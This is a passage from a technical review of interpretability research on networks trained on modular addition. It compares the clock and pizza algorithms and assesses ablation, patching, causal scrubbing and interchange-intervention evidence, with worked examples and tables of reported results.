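In the main network, 79 neurons don't belong to any cluster. Balcells notes that they seem to fire on every input. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, so a neuron that always fires only computes a weighted sum. It can pass on products made by the attention heads, but it can't make new ones. It can also carry several frequencies without multiplying them together, which may be why no single frequency dominates. Removing these neurons raises the loss, but their exact role is unclear.

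The largest gap in the explanation concerns the other 433 neurons. At three of the five key frequencies, attention supplies only separate waves in a and b, but the neurons output products of those waves. Measuring how well a polynomial fits a neuron's output doesn't explain how ReLU produces these products. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) makes this criticism of the earlier work, which described the rest of the network in detail but treated the ReLU layer as a black box.

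## Testing the circuit by removing and replacing its parts

A formula can fit a network's activations closely and still describe something the network doesn't use. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of a small network in which a probe, a model trained to read a quantity out of the activations, finds information that has no effect on the output. A Fourier fit could fail in the same way. If a neuron held a perfect wave of frequency 5 but all its outgoing weights were zero, the FVE would be 100%, yet deleting the wave wouldn't change the output.

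Removing a part of the network, called ablation, tests whether that part is necessary, while removing everything else tests whether it is sufficient. A part can be sufficient without being necessary if another part does the same job. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) compares ablation with patching, which inserts a part's activations from a different run. Without further assumptions, the effect of one does not limit the effect of the other, so researchers need to run both.

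### Removing frequencies

For each of the 56 frequencies, Nanda and colleagues took the two-dimensional DFT of the logits, set all the terms of that frequency to zero, transformed the result back and computed the loss. Removing any of the five key frequencies raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did not raise it.

They then kept only 40 of the 12,769 terms, which matches eight for each key frequency. The loss fell from 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.24 × 10⁻⁸, so the key frequencies were sufficient.

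The four networks with other random seeds behaved the same way. Removing all the key frequencies at once raised their losses to between 6.5 and 11, which is worse than the loss of ln 113, or 4.73, from giving all 113 answers the same probability. Keeping only the key frequencies lowered their losses by 70% to 74%. Versions of these two measurements, called excluded and restricted loss, also let researchers follow the circuit through training.

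These ablations edit the logits, after the network has finished computing. They show which output waves the answers depend on, but any network whose logits contained the same five frequencies would respond in much the same way, however it had produced them, so editing an earlier stage is a stronger test of the circuit.

Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, did this with p = 31, which has 15 distinct frequencies. Their networks had two hidden layers of 256 neurons and no attention. They ranked the frequencies by their strength in the first layer's weights, then removed some from those weights and measured accuracy on unseen pairs. As a control, they also removed frequencies chosen at random.

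| Number of frequencies | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the strongest | 23% | 57% | 86% | 97% |
| Keep only random ones | 10% | 21% | 40% | 58% |
| Remove the strongest | 83% | 44% | 19% | 6% |
| Remove random ones | 94% | 83% | 62% | 44% |

The strongest frequencies matter more than random ones for every number of frequencies tested, which supports the Fourier account. But the key frequencies are not sharply separated from the rest. The two strongest are far from sufficient on their own, and the network still gets 83% of the answers right without them.

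Riemenschneider and Frank (2026) got a cleaner result at p = 113 in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*. They trained transformers on modular arithmetic in two "languages" that use separate symbols for the same numbers. In each of the 100 networks they analysed, removing the Fourier directions they had selected lowered accuracy by at least 96.1 percentage points.

Accuracy is often too coarse for these tests because it may not change when a frequency that the network uses is removed. Suppose that a network for p = 13 uses frequencies 1 and 5, and that each contributes a wave of amplitude 10 to the logits. The correct answer then leads by 13.1 logits, and the loss is 0.000008. Removing frequency 1 cuts the lead to 1.1 and raises the loss to 0.51, but the correct answer still has the highest logit for every pair, so accuracy stays at 100%.

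Large effects can be uninformative too. When Nanda and colleagues set the output of the attention heads to zero, the loss rose to 24.3. But a and b can reach the "=" position only through attention, so the loss would rise sharply whatever algorithm the network used.

### Replacing parts with formulas

If a formula correctly describes a part of the network, the network should work about as well when the formula replaces that part. Nanda and colleagues made several such replacements. In other tests, they only removed what the algorithm doesn't need.

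| Change | Loss | Equivalent change in the lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ | 0 |
| Replace 433 neurons with their single-frequency polynomials | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ | −0.03 |
| Replace the S-shaped curve in attention with a straight line | 2.12 × 10⁻⁷ | +0.13 |
| Keep only the ten directions that W_L uses | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ | +0.71 |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ | +1.20 |
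| Keep only each neuron's waves in a + b | 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ | +1.47 |
| Replace the logits with the fitted formula | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ | +1.63 |

The last column converts each loss into logits, because ratios between such tiny losses are hard to judge. A loss of 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ means that all the wrong answers together get a probability of about one in four million. The correct answer then leads by 15 to 20 logits, depending on how evenly that probability is split among the wrong answers. When losses are this small, adding x to the lead on every pair divides the loss by eˣ. The fitted formula makes the loss five times smaller, which is the same effect as adding only 1.63 logits to the lead on every pair.

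The same conversion can be applied to the skip connection around the neurons, which Nanda and colleagues ignored because the loss stayed tiny without it. Setting the connection to zero raises the loss as much as lowering the lead by 1.33 logits would, and replacing it with its average is equivalent to lowering the lead by 1.10 logits. If these effects are small enough to ignore, then the improvements in the table, which are about as large, are weak evidence for the algorithm.

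Replacing 433 neurons with polynomials barely changes the loss. This is the smallest change in the table and the best evidence. The polynomials keep each neuron's waves in a alone and b alone, which the clock algorithm doesn't need. They seem to capture nearly everything the rest of the network uses from those neurons, but the other 79 neurons ran as normal.

Nanda and colleagues also ran the opposite of the test in the fourth row, removing the ten directions and keeping the rest of the neurons' activations. The loss rose to 5.27, again worse than guessing. They conclude that the network relies on these ten directions and no others. The earlier fit of W_L already made this likely, because W_L has only very small weights outside the ten directions. The test also shows that no large activations were making up for those small weights.

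### Why the simplified network does better

Five of the six replacements lowered the loss. A perfect description of the network would leave the loss unchanged, because it would reproduce the network's imperfections too. A lower loss therefore indicates a mismatch between the description and the network, just as a higher loss would.

Part of the explanation is that every wave cos(w_k(a + b − c)) in the logit formula peaks at the correct answer. As long as the fitted heights are positive, the formula ranks that answer first for every pair, even if it fits the network badly. In Sager and colleagues' standard networks, waves of this form explained only 57% of the variance in the logits. But waves fitted only to the training pairs gave the right answer for every unseen pair, while the networks themselves scored about 99.8%. In networks that Sager and colleagues trained with a modified learning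 rule, the waves explained 42% of the variance and again made no errors, while the networks scored about 97.6%.

A low loss after this replacement shows only that the algorithm solves the task. The 95% fit to the logits and the neuron replacement are better evidence that the network runs the algorithm.

The formula must also leave out something the network does that raises the loss. Irregular noise in the logits would be enough, because it usually raises the logit of at least one wrong answer and so reduces the lead. The average loss also depends mostly on the pairs with the smallest leads. If the lead were normally distributed across pairs with a standard deviation of 1.8 logits, the average loss would be about five times as high as with a constant lead, which is roughly the gap between the real network and the fitted formula. Sager and colleagues' figures also suggest that the omitted part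 reduces the lead. The fitted waves alone gave an average lead of 6.1 to 6.8 logits, while the full networks had leads of about 5 on their training pairs.

The network can't switch to the cleaner formula because it has to build its waves from ReLU's straight pieces. Making all the logits about a tenth larger would also lower the loss, but this requires larger weights, which weight decay penalises.

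The omitted part could also contain a second algorithm. Sager and colleagues compared this part across networks with different starting weights and found a correlation of 0.235, which they interpret as little evidence for a shared second computation. The low correlation is weak evidence against a second algorithm, because even the full logits correlated at only 0.446 between networks that all passed the same tests for the Fourier algorithm. A second algorithm that used different frequencies in each network could easily produce a low correlation too.

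### Zero, average or another input

A researcher can also set a part to its average over all inputs, or to its value on a different input, instead of to zero. For a single wave, the average is zero, because sines and cosines average to zero over the full range of inputs. But a ReLU neuron's output is never negative, so its average is above zero if it ever fires. Setting such a neuron to zero removes a constant that later layers may depend on, as well as any information about a and b.

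Sager and colleagues ran into this problem with networks trained using AdamW, which Nanda and colleagues also used. In these networks, 20 to 50 first-layer neurons fired on every input and added a constant offset to all the logits. Setting these neurons to zero changed the logit of the correct answer a lot, so they looked important. But replacing them with their average values changed accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points. The 79 neurons outside the clusters in Nanda and colleagues' network also seem to fire on every input, so replacing them with their averages would be a fairer test than removing them.

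Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) also argues against using averages. A part may never take its average value on any real input, and later layers can respond unpredictably to such a value. The paper recommends using the part's activation on a randomly chosen input, which keeps its usual range of values and breaks only the link to the current input.

The choice of replacement affects the size of the result. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) compares zeros, averages and activations from a chosen alternative input as replacements in one language model. All three gave the same overall pattern, but activations from the alternative input lowered accuracy most, since they supply misleading information rather than none.

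### Swapping parts between inputs

Researchers can also test a hypothesized algorithm by replacing some of a network's activations with those from a different input and checking whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Geiger and colleagues call this an interchange intervention. Their example is a network that adds three numbers and may do so by adding the first two and then the third. To test this, a researcher runs the network on (1, 2, 3) and on (4, 5, 6). The researcher then repeats the first run, but replaces the activations that supposedly hold the sum of the first two numbers with those from the second run. If the hypothesis is right, the output is 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. According to Geiger and colleagues, if such predictions hold for every pair of inputs, the location of those activations both contains the partial sum and passes it on to the output.

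The clock algorithm makes more surprising predictions, because each frequency carries its own copy of the answer. Take the network for p = 13 with frequencies 1 and 5. Run it on 9 + 7, which gives 3, and on 12 + 8, which gives 7. Then run 9 + 7 again, but replace the activations of the frequency-5 neurons with those from 12 + 8. The score of each candidate c should now be

cos(w_1(3 − c)) + cos(w_5(7 − c))

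| Candidate c | Frequency 1, sum 3 | Frequency 5, sum 7 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.77 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 1.45 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| 7 | −0.35 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 1.00 | −0.97 | 0.03 |

Each entry is rounded separately. The other eight candidates score 0.53 or less, so the network should answer 2, which is not the sum of either pair. The number 2 scores highest because it is next to 3 on the frequency-1 circle and next to 7 on the frequency-5 circle, where the order runs 12, 7, 2, 10. An ablation would be a weaker test, because removing frequency 5 would leave 3 in first place, as would many other changes that did no serious damage.

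In a real network, the part to swap may be a direction that runs through many neurons. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) extends the formal definition to such cases and calls these swaps distributed interchange interventions. The results are usually summarized as interchange intervention accuracy, which *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) defines as the share of swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same output. That definition also allows parts from several inputs at once, so each frequency could come from a different pair. With five key frequencies and 113 possible sums for each, there are about 18 billion combinations, so a researcher can test only a sample. *PLOT* (2026) cautions that a high score supports the match between network and algorithm on the pairs tested but doesn't prove that the match is exact.

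Redwood Research's causal scrubbing method instead swaps activations in ways that should have no effect if a hypothesis about the circuit is correct. Under the clock account, the useful part of a frequency cluster's output depends only on a + b. For 9 + 7, a researcher would take the activations of the frequency-1 neurons from another pair that sums to 3 modulo 13, such as 1 + 2, and those of the frequency-5 neurons from a third, such as 12 + 4. Activations of neurons that supposedly don't matter can come from any pair. The method makes all these replacements at once, over many random draws, and compares the average loss with the original. All the activations within a cluster must come from the same pair, because they also contain waves in a alone and b alone, which otherwise wouldn't cancel.

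One researcher tested the modular addition results with a hand-made version of causal scrubbing and wrote in a comment under the post that they "held up quite well", but gave no figures. Other explanations have done less well. Redwood Research tested three claims about a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. Together, the claims recovered only 72% of the network's performance.

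Causal scrubbing can also pass a wrong hypothesis, because it makes only the swaps that the hypothesis allows. If a cluster stored each of the 13 sums as an arbitrary code without waves, swaps between pairs with equal sums would still change nothing. The mixed swap in the example would reveal the error, because the answer 2 depends on the order of the numbers around both circles.

Redwood Research describes how an explanation can also score too well by leaving out parts of the network that work against the main mechanism. On inputs where the mechanism gives the right answer, these parts only make the output worse, so scrambling them improves the score and can hide that the explanation is incomplete. The formula for the logits may benefit in the same way. Comparing the altered logits with the originals pair by pair would reveal such omissions, because improvements on some pairs could not cancel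 damage on others.

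## Telling apart algorithms that share the same embeddings

The clock and pizza algorithms both start from circles in the embeddings, so the spectrum of W_E can't separate them. On each circle, the clock multiplies the coordinates of a by those of b, while the pizza averages the two points. Zhong and colleagues found the pizza in networks that differ only slightly from the one Nanda and colleagues studied. Other researchers read this as evidence against universality, the hypothesis that similar networks trained on the same task learn similar circuits. A later group denies that the two algorithms are distinct.

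### The pizza algorithm

Place a and b on the circle of frequency k and take the point halfway between them. Its two coordinates are

½(cos w_k a + cos w_k b) = cos(w_k(a − b)/2) cos(w_k(a + b)/2)

½(sin w_k a + sin w_k b) = cos(w_k(a − b)/2) sin(w_k(a + b)/2)

The last factor in each equation depends only on a + b and gives the direction of the midpoint. The factor that both equations share depends only on a − b, and its size, |cos(w_k(a − b)/2)|, is the midpoint's distance from the centre. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum modulo p therefore lie on one line through the centre, at different distances along it. The points nearest that line form two opposite slices out of 2p, which gives the algorithm its name.

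The line lies at half the angle of the sum, so the network still has to double the angle. Write t for w_k(a + b)/2. The midpoint's coordinates are cos t and sin t, each multiplied by the shared factor. Taking absolute values and subtracting gives nearly the right result, because

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

with an error of at most 0.17. The angle 2t is w_k(a + b), the angle of the sum. Turning the axes by 45 degrees and repeating the subtraction gives the sine of the same angle. ReLU neurons can supply absolute values, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and no step has to multiply a quantity from a by a quantity from b. The comparison with each candidate c then works as in the clock, and the logits are

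Σ |cos(w_k(a − b)/2)| cos(w_k(a + b − c))

The clock's logits are the same sum without the first factor.

For p = 13 with frequencies 1 and 5, the pairs (11, 5) and (9, 7) both have the answer 3. But 11 and 5 are almost opposite each other on the frequency-1 circle, so their factor is only 0.12 at frequency 1, compared with 0.57 at frequency 5. The correct answer scores 0.69 and the best wrong answers, 8 and 11, score 0.41, so the lead is 0.28. The clock would give every pair, including this one, a lead of 1.31.

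| Pair | Factor, k = 1 | Factor, k = 5 | Lead with the pizza | Lead with the clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 + 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| 9 + 7 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 1.04 | 1.31 |
| 2 + 1 | 0.97 | 0.35 | 0.73 | 1.31 |
| 11 + 5 | 0.12 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 1.31 |

If p is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, so the factor never reaches zero. Its smallest value, sin(π/(2p)), gets closer to zero as p grows. It is 0.12 for p = 13 and 0.03 for p = 59, the modulus that Zhong and colleagues used.

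They prove that any weighted sum of the cosines and sines of w_k a and w_k b that treats a and b alike equals cos(w_k(a − b)/2) times some function of a + b, so the factor doesn't depend on this particular method. They therefore identify the pizza algorithm by the pattern in its logits, whatever neurons produce it.

### Two measures

Zhong and colleagues compared two one-layer transformers. Model B has ordinary attention. In Model A, attention is fixed at equal weights for a and b, so the attention layer can only add their embeddings. Zhong and colleagues also defined two measures for sorting such networks automatically.

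Gradient symmetricity uses the gradients of a logit with respect to the two embedding vectors. Each gradient lists how much the logit changes when one coordinate of the embedding changes slightly. With Q for the logit of candidate c on the pair (a, b),

gradient symmetricity = average of the cosine of the angle between ∂Q/∂E_a and ∂Q/∂E_b

over a random sample of 100 triples (a, b, c). If a network uses only the sum E_a + E_b, the two gradients are identical and the score is 100%. For an ideal clock, working out the derivatives gives a cosine of cos(w_k(a − b)), which averages to zero over all pairs.

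Distance irrelevance uses only the logit of the correct answer:

distance irrelevance = (average over d of the standard deviation among pairs with b − a = d) / (standard deviation among all pairs)

In an ideal pizza, pairs with the same difference have the same correct logit, so the score is 0. According to Zhong and colleagues, pizzas typically score between 0 and 0.4 and clocks between 0.4 and 1.

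| | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (constant attention, pizza) | 99.37% | 0.17 |
| Model B (ordinary attention, clock) | 33.36% | 0.85 |

(One sentence later in their paper swaps the two labels, but the measurements leave no doubt about which model is which.)

Model A is close to the ideal pizza on both measures. Model B is harder to classify. Its gradient symmetricity is a third of the way from the ideal clock to the ideal pizza, which shows that it isn't a pizza but not that it is a clock. Distance irrelevance is undefined for an ideal clock, because every pair gets the same correct logit and the score becomes 0/0. In a network close to the clock, the score therefore describes the pattern of the remaining variation in the correct logits, regardless of its size. A network whose correct logits vary by only 1% would still get a score near 0 if that 1%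 depended on a − b.

When the two measures conflict, Zhong and colleagues treat low distance irrelevance as the decisive sign of the pizza algorithm. They use high gradient symmetricity only to rule out the clock algorithm.

### Isolating single circles

Several frequencies contribute to each logit, which blurs the patterns. Zhong and colleagues therefore replaced the embedding matrix with a version that keeps only two of its principal components, so that the embeddings form a single circle, and ran the rest of the network unchanged.

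With one circle, Model A answered 32.8% of the pairs correctly, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b. Both algorithms would lose accuracy with one circle, but the errors should depend on a − b only in the pizza algorithm. Model B's errors did not depend on it. Keeping three circles raised Model A's accuracy to 91.4% and Model B's to 100%, so combining circles corrects errors that occur with only one.

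On Model A's three main circles, taken in isolation, the pizza formula explained between 99.2% and 99.3% of the variance in the logits, and the clock formula explained about 75%. The formulas differ only by the factor |cos(w_k(a − b)/2)|, so the clock formula would explain about 80% of the variance even if the logits followed the pizza formula exactly. The 75% therefore does not mean that the clock algorithm accounts for three-quarters of Model A's computation.

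Zhong and colleagues report these fits only for Model A. For Model B, they show that the correct logits after isolation depend on a + b but not on a − b. The clock predicts the lack of dependence on a − b, but it doesn't predict the dependence on a + b. They conjecture that the network computes the angle of the sum almost without error, and that the last step, comparing this angle with the candidates, is imperfect when the other circles are missing.

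They also found the pizza algorithm in the weights of a related network, which adds the two embeddings and passes the result through two ReLU layers. Removing the second ReLU left accuracy at 100% and slightly lowered the loss, so it did nothing useful. Nearly every hidden neuron served only one circle. For the first circle, they wrote out the weights of all 44 neurons and plotted their combined output against t, the angle of the midpoint. The result was close to a pure wave in 2t, so the neurons do double the angle. This is the most direct evidence for the pizza algorithm because it comes from the mechanism itself rather than from the logits.

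### How attention and width change the algorithm

To see what determines the choice, Zhong and colleagues trained many networks between Model A and Model B. They replaced each attention matrix M with

αM + (1 − α)J

where J is a matrix of ones and α is the attention rate. At α = 1 the network has ordinary attention, and at α = 0 it has constant attention. (The background section of *Modular addition without black-boxes* reverses this scale.)

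In "The Clock and the Pizza", one-layer networks of width 128 learned the pizza algorithm at low attention rates and the clock algorithm at high rates, with a fairly sharp change between them. A second experiment also varied the width from 32 to 512, and the change came at a higher attention rate in wider networks. The paper's explanation is that wider networks have more capable linear layers, while each attention weight remains a single number at any width, so wider networks gain less from multiplying through attention.

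This trend suggests that a wide enough network might learn the pizza algorithm even with ordinary attention (α = 1). After several tries, training transformers of width 1024 in this setting produced one with a gradient symmetricity of 99.5% and a distance irrelevance of 0.156. Ordinary attention therefore allows a network to learn the clock algorithm but doesn't guarantee that it will.

The boundary describes only networks with circular embeddings, because their plots leave out the others, which made up about two thirds of the one-layer runs. The change persisted when they swapped ReLU for a smoother function, gave a and b separate embeddings, or added an "=" symbol. In networks without attention, feeding the neurons the two embeddings side by side instead of their sum had a much larger effect, giving very high distance irrelevance and usually non-circular embeddings.

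Networks near the boundary may be mixtures in which some circles act as clocks and others as pizzas. Nanda and colleagues' network could be one, because its attention heads supply products at only two of its five key frequencies, but its outputs at the other three are also close to a clock's, even without multiplication in attention. A single wave in a + b explains at least 93% of the variance in each of the ten directions that W_L reads, whereas it would explain about 80% for an exact pizza.

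### Pairs on opposite sides of the circle

The pizza algorithm is weak on pairs like (11, 5), whose midpoint is near the centre of the circle. Using several frequencies helps, because two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually closer on another. Zhong and colleagues also found a more specific remedy in Model A, where each of the three main circles has a second circle of twice the frequency, which they call an accompanying pizza.

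On a circle of frequency 2k, the midpoint of a and b is

cos(w_k(a − b)) · (cos(w_k(a + b)), sin(w_k(a + b)))

This point is already at the angle of the sum, so the network doesn't have to double anything. Comparing it with the candidates and reversing the sign adds this term to the logits:

−cos(w_k(a − b)) cos(w_k(a + b − c))

If a and b are opposite on the original circle, w_k(a − b) is close to 180 degrees, so the first cosine is close to −1 and the term favours the correct answer at nearly full strength. For (11, 5) at frequency 1, the main pizza's wave has height 0.12 and the accompanying pizza's wave has height 0.97. For a pair like (8, 8), the accompanying wave has height −1 and counts against the correct answer, so the network must give it less weight than the main one.

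A suitable weight makes the combination almost the same as a clock. The factor |cos(x/2)|, with x for w_k(a − b), is itself a sum of waves:

|cos(x/2)| = 0.64 + 0.42 cos x − 0.08 cos 2x + …

An accompanying pizza with weight 0.42 cancels the cos x term and leaves a factor that ranges from 0.42 to 0.72, instead of from 0 to 1. In the example with p = 13, the leads of the different pairs would then fall between 0.75 and 0.87, instead of between 0.28 and 1.31.

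When Zhong and colleagues isolated the accompanying pizza's circles in Model A, its formula explained more than 97% of the variance in the logits. These are the three circles mentioned earlier whose removal barely lowered the finished network's accuracy, and with them alone it answered only 16.7% of the pairs correctly. In a similar network, 600 epochs into training, removing one such circle lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the accompanying circles form early to cover the weak pairs, and that weight decay later shrinks their role.

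*Modular addition without black-boxes* describes networks that kept the correction. They also have constant attention and p = 59, so their attention can't multiply a by b. Yet the clock formula explained 98% of the variance in the main network's logits, while the pizza formula explained only 86%.

To find out why, the paper splits ReLU into two parts, x/2 and |x|/2. For the logits that come from the absolute value alone, the order reversed, and the pizza formula explained 99% and the clock formula 85%. The rest of the explanation is a second, weaker frequency in each neuron, almost always twice the main one. Neurons with main frequency 12 also carried a wave of frequency 24. For main frequency 22 the second was 15, which is equivalent to 44 when p is 59. The phase of the second wave was about twice that of the first plus 180 degrees, and this extra half-turn supplies the minus sign. Summed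 over a cluster, the second waves contribute a multiple of

−cos(w_k(a − b)) cos(w_k(a + b − c))

which is exactly the accompanying pizza. The pattern isn't peculiar to one network either. Across 151 random seeds, about 84% of the neurons had a second frequency that was twice the first.

Different training settings may explain why these corrections lasted while Model A's faded. Both studies used the AdamW optimiser, but Zhong and colleagues used a weight decay of 2 and 20,000 epochs, while *Modular addition without black-boxes* used a weight decay of 0.01 and 10,000 epochs. If weight decay removes the accompanying circles, weaker decay should preserve them.

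Here, the logits of a corrected pizza algorithm fit the clock formula better than the pizza formula, so a good fit to the clock formula is poor evidence that a network multiplies waves in its attention layer.

### Simple neurons, discs and tori

The objection that clock and pizza are the same thing starts from the neurons. In the simple-neuron model of McCracken and colleagues, a neuron's pre-activation is one wave in a plus one wave in b, both of the same frequency:

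cos(w_k a + φ_a) + cos(w_k b + φ_b)

The phases φ_a and φ_b differ from neuron to neuron. They found that this model closely fits first-layer neurons in transformers with constant or ordinary attention and in networks without attention. In networks without attention, they could replace the neurons in every layer with sums of such waves and keep 100% accuracy. In transformers this worked only for the first layer, because later layers also contained waves in a + b. They interpret all of these networks as versions of one abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem.

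The simple-neuron model and the polynomfits of Nanda and colleagues can both hold for the same neuron, although *On the geometry and topology of representations* presents them as contradictory. The simple-neuron model describes a neuron's input as a sum of two waves. Nanda and colleagues fitted the neuron's output with polynomials that include products of waves, and applying ReLU to the sum creates such products.

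*On the geometry and topology of representations* (December 2025) works out what the model implies for a whole frequency cluster. If the two phases of each neuron are equal, the angle-addition rule gives

cos(w_k a + φ) + cos(w_k b + φ) = cos φ (cos w_k a + cos w_k b) − sin φ (sin w_k a + sin w_k b)

Every neuron in the cluster then mixes the same two numbers, which are twice the coordinates of the pizza's midpoint. Plotting the cluster's pre-activations for all pairs gives a flat disc. If the phases are independent, the cluster carries four numbers, the cosines and sines of w_k a and w_k b, and the pairs lie on a torus, with one angle for a and another for b.

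The clock, as Zhong and colleagues define it, predicts a third shape. If attention has already multiplied the waves, the neurons should receive cos(w_k(a + b)) and sin(w_k(a + b)), and all pairs with the same sum should map to the same point on a circle. No simple neuron can produce this, because a wave in a plus a wave in b contains no wave in a + b. The theorem excludes the clock by assumption, so we still need to check whether the neurons of trained networks fit that assumption.

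The most telling test uses two networks that Zhong and colleagues published, one as an example of the pizza and the other of the clock. *On the geometry and topology of representations* applies principal component analysis to the pre-activations of one frequency cluster in each network. In both, two components explained more than 99% of the variance, and the points formed the disc. In a network that receives the two embeddings side by side, four components each explained about 25% of the variance, as expected for the torus.

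These pre-activations are a good place to look because they come directly after attention, where the clock should already have formed its circle. Waves in a + b can make up at most 1% of the cluster's variance, and for simple neurons, explaining 99% of the variance means that the two phases typically differ by no more than about 11 degrees. However, the result covers only one cluster in one clock network, and it concerns the input to the neurons, so it doesn't show that the two networks produce the same logits.

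A second observation is weaker. In both the clock and pizza networks, the paper adds up the outputs of all the neurons in a cluster and finds that the totals are largest where a is close to b. It concludes that the logits of both networks must depend on a − b. But each network weights the neurons before adding them, and the doubled frequencies show that such weighting can remove most of the dependence on a − b.

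### Hundreds of retrained networks

To go beyond single examples, *On the geometry and topology of representations* reports on 703 newly trained one-hidden-layer networks for each of four architectures. The main text can be read as 703 in total, but the appendix twice gives the number per architecture. Two of the architectures are transformers, one with constant attention and one with ordinary attention. The other two have no attention and take the embeddings either summed or concatenated.

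For each neuron, the paper records the pair (a, b) that activates it most. A simple neuron with equal phases peaks where a = b. In both transformers, and in the network that adds the embeddings, the peaks cluster along this diagonal. In the network that receives the embeddings side by side, they spread over the whole grid. A neuron whose activation was a pure wave in a + b would have a ridge of equally high peaks, most of them off the diagonal, so the clustering suggests that such neurons are uncommon.

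The paper compares these distributions using the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance that is 0 for identical distributions. The distance was about 0.02 to 0.03 between the two transformers, depending on the estimate, and 0.17 to 0.21 between either transformer and the side-by-side network. The distance between the two transformers was still statistically significant, so they are similar but not identical.

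Zhong and colleagues' own measures give more mixed results. The two transformers were fairly close on distance irrelevance, at 0.21 apart. On gradient symmetricity they were 0.78 apart, more than half the largest distance between any two architectures on that measure (1.35). Neither measure classified every network correctly, but gradient symmetricity still detects a real difference between constant and ordinary attention. Both transformers were also far from the network that adds the embeddings on both measures. Zhong and colleagues conclude from this in the appendix that the transformers are not performing vector addition, which fits poorly with the main text's claim that all three networks are nearly the same.

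The training settings also limit the comparison with the original study.

| | Zhong and colleagues | *On the geometry and topology of representations* |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs for training | 80% | 90% |
| Hidden neurons | 512 at the default width | 1,024 (512 in one experiment) |
| Pairs per training step | All of the training pairs | 59 |
| Regularisation | Weight decay of 2 | L2 penalty of 0.000025 (ordinary attention) or 0.000001 (constant attention) |

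Weight decay and an L2 penalty both push weights towards zero but act differently in these optimisers, so the numbers in the last row aren't directly comparable. The retrained networks also have twice as many neurons for embeddings of the same size, which might favour the pizza algorithm if Zhong and colleagues are right that stronger linear layers favour it. The 703 networks show what happens under the newer settings, but the evidence about the original settings comes from the two published networks.

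For deeper networks, the paper counts the holes in each cluster's shape, using 100 random seeds per model. A disc has no holes and a circle has one. First-layer clusters in both kinds of transformer were mostly discs. From the second layer on, they either became circles or stayed discs for a while, and ordinary attention left fewer of these temporary discs. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues) describes the same sequence in the older vocabulary. Both architectures have pizza neurons in the first layer, and clock-like waves in a + b appear in later layers and in the logits.

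### Whether there are two algorithms or one

Zhong and colleagues have shown that constant attention leads to the Pizza algorithm, with evidence ranging from the logits to the weights. In their experiments, networks with ordinary attention usually behaved differently. In the newer study, however, the two kinds of transformer overlap substantially on both gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance, although gradient symmetricity separates them better. Zhong and colleagues' evidence that attention performs the multiplication in Model B is also indirect, because they inferred it from gradients and logits and did not examine the neurons' inputs.

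*On the geometry and topology of representations* exploits this gap. In at least one published clock network, the inputs to the neurons form a disc, as they do in the pizza. But the paper's conclusion that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice" is too strong. Some first-layer neurons in its own transformers carry a wave in a + b, as do two of the heads in Nanda and colleagues' network. Even a small component of this kind before the neurons could still affect the answer, and neither study tested this by removing it.

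Part of the disagreement is about what counts as the same algorithm. The constant-attention network of *Modular addition without black-boxes* is nearly a clock if the logits define the algorithm, while Zhong and colleagues' published clock is nearly a pizza if the first-layer pre-activations define it. In the three-step account by Nanda and colleagues, the attention heads and the ReLU neurons can share the multiplication, so a network with a disc in the first layer could still fit that account. The narrower claim that attention alone multiplies the waves is harder to defend.

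The universality hypothesis seems better supported than it did in 2023, at least for the first layer of transformers that add these numbers. The torus in the side-by-side networks is still a different representation. *On the geometry and topology of representations* counts it as part of the same family because the disc is a projection of the torus, but grouping them this way makes the hypothesis easier to satisfy.

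Zhong and colleagues don't seem to have published a reply, and later papers have mostly kept the old names. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) presents the clock and the pizza as two solutions to the same task and mentions the attempt to unify them. Riemenschneider and Frank (October 2026) still call the standard network's algorithm the clock, with a footnote that other setups may produce other algorithms.

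A more decisive experiment would use Zhong and colleagues' settings at many attention rates and measure how much of each cluster's pre-activations consists of waves in a + b. Deleting those waves would show whether the network depends on them. If the loss barely changed even at full attention, the clock, as Zhong and colleagues define it, would explain little of the network's behavior. If the loss rose sharply above some attention rate, there would be two mechanisms after all, even if the neurons' inputs were close to a disc in both.

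## Explaining the ReLU layer and proving a bound on its output

Nanda and colleagues described the waves that enter and leave the ReLU neurons, and Zhong and colleagues showed that the neurons double an angle. Both groups' evidence for what happens inside the ReLU layer came from running the network on every input.

*Modular addition without black-boxes* does not count a list of the layer's outputs for every input as an explanation, because the list only restates what the layer does. Its stricter target is to bound the layer's output from the weights alone, with an amount of arithmetic proportional to the number of weights. For its main network, the constant-attention transformer with p = 59, running all 3,481 input pairs through a 512 × 128 weight matrix takes about 228 million multiplications, compared with a target of roughly 69,000.

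### The phases of the neurons

A cosine and a sine of the same frequency add up to one wave with amplitude r and phase φ:

A cos x + B sin x = r cos(x + φ)

The earlier analyses mostly worked with A and B. Converting the weights to amplitudes and phases reveals a pattern that those coefficients hide.

In this network, neuron i in the cluster of frequency k receives the pre-activation

r_i [cos(w_k a + φ_i) + cos(w_k b + φ_i)]

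and adds its output to the logit of candidate c with the weight

q_i cos(w_k c + ψ_i)

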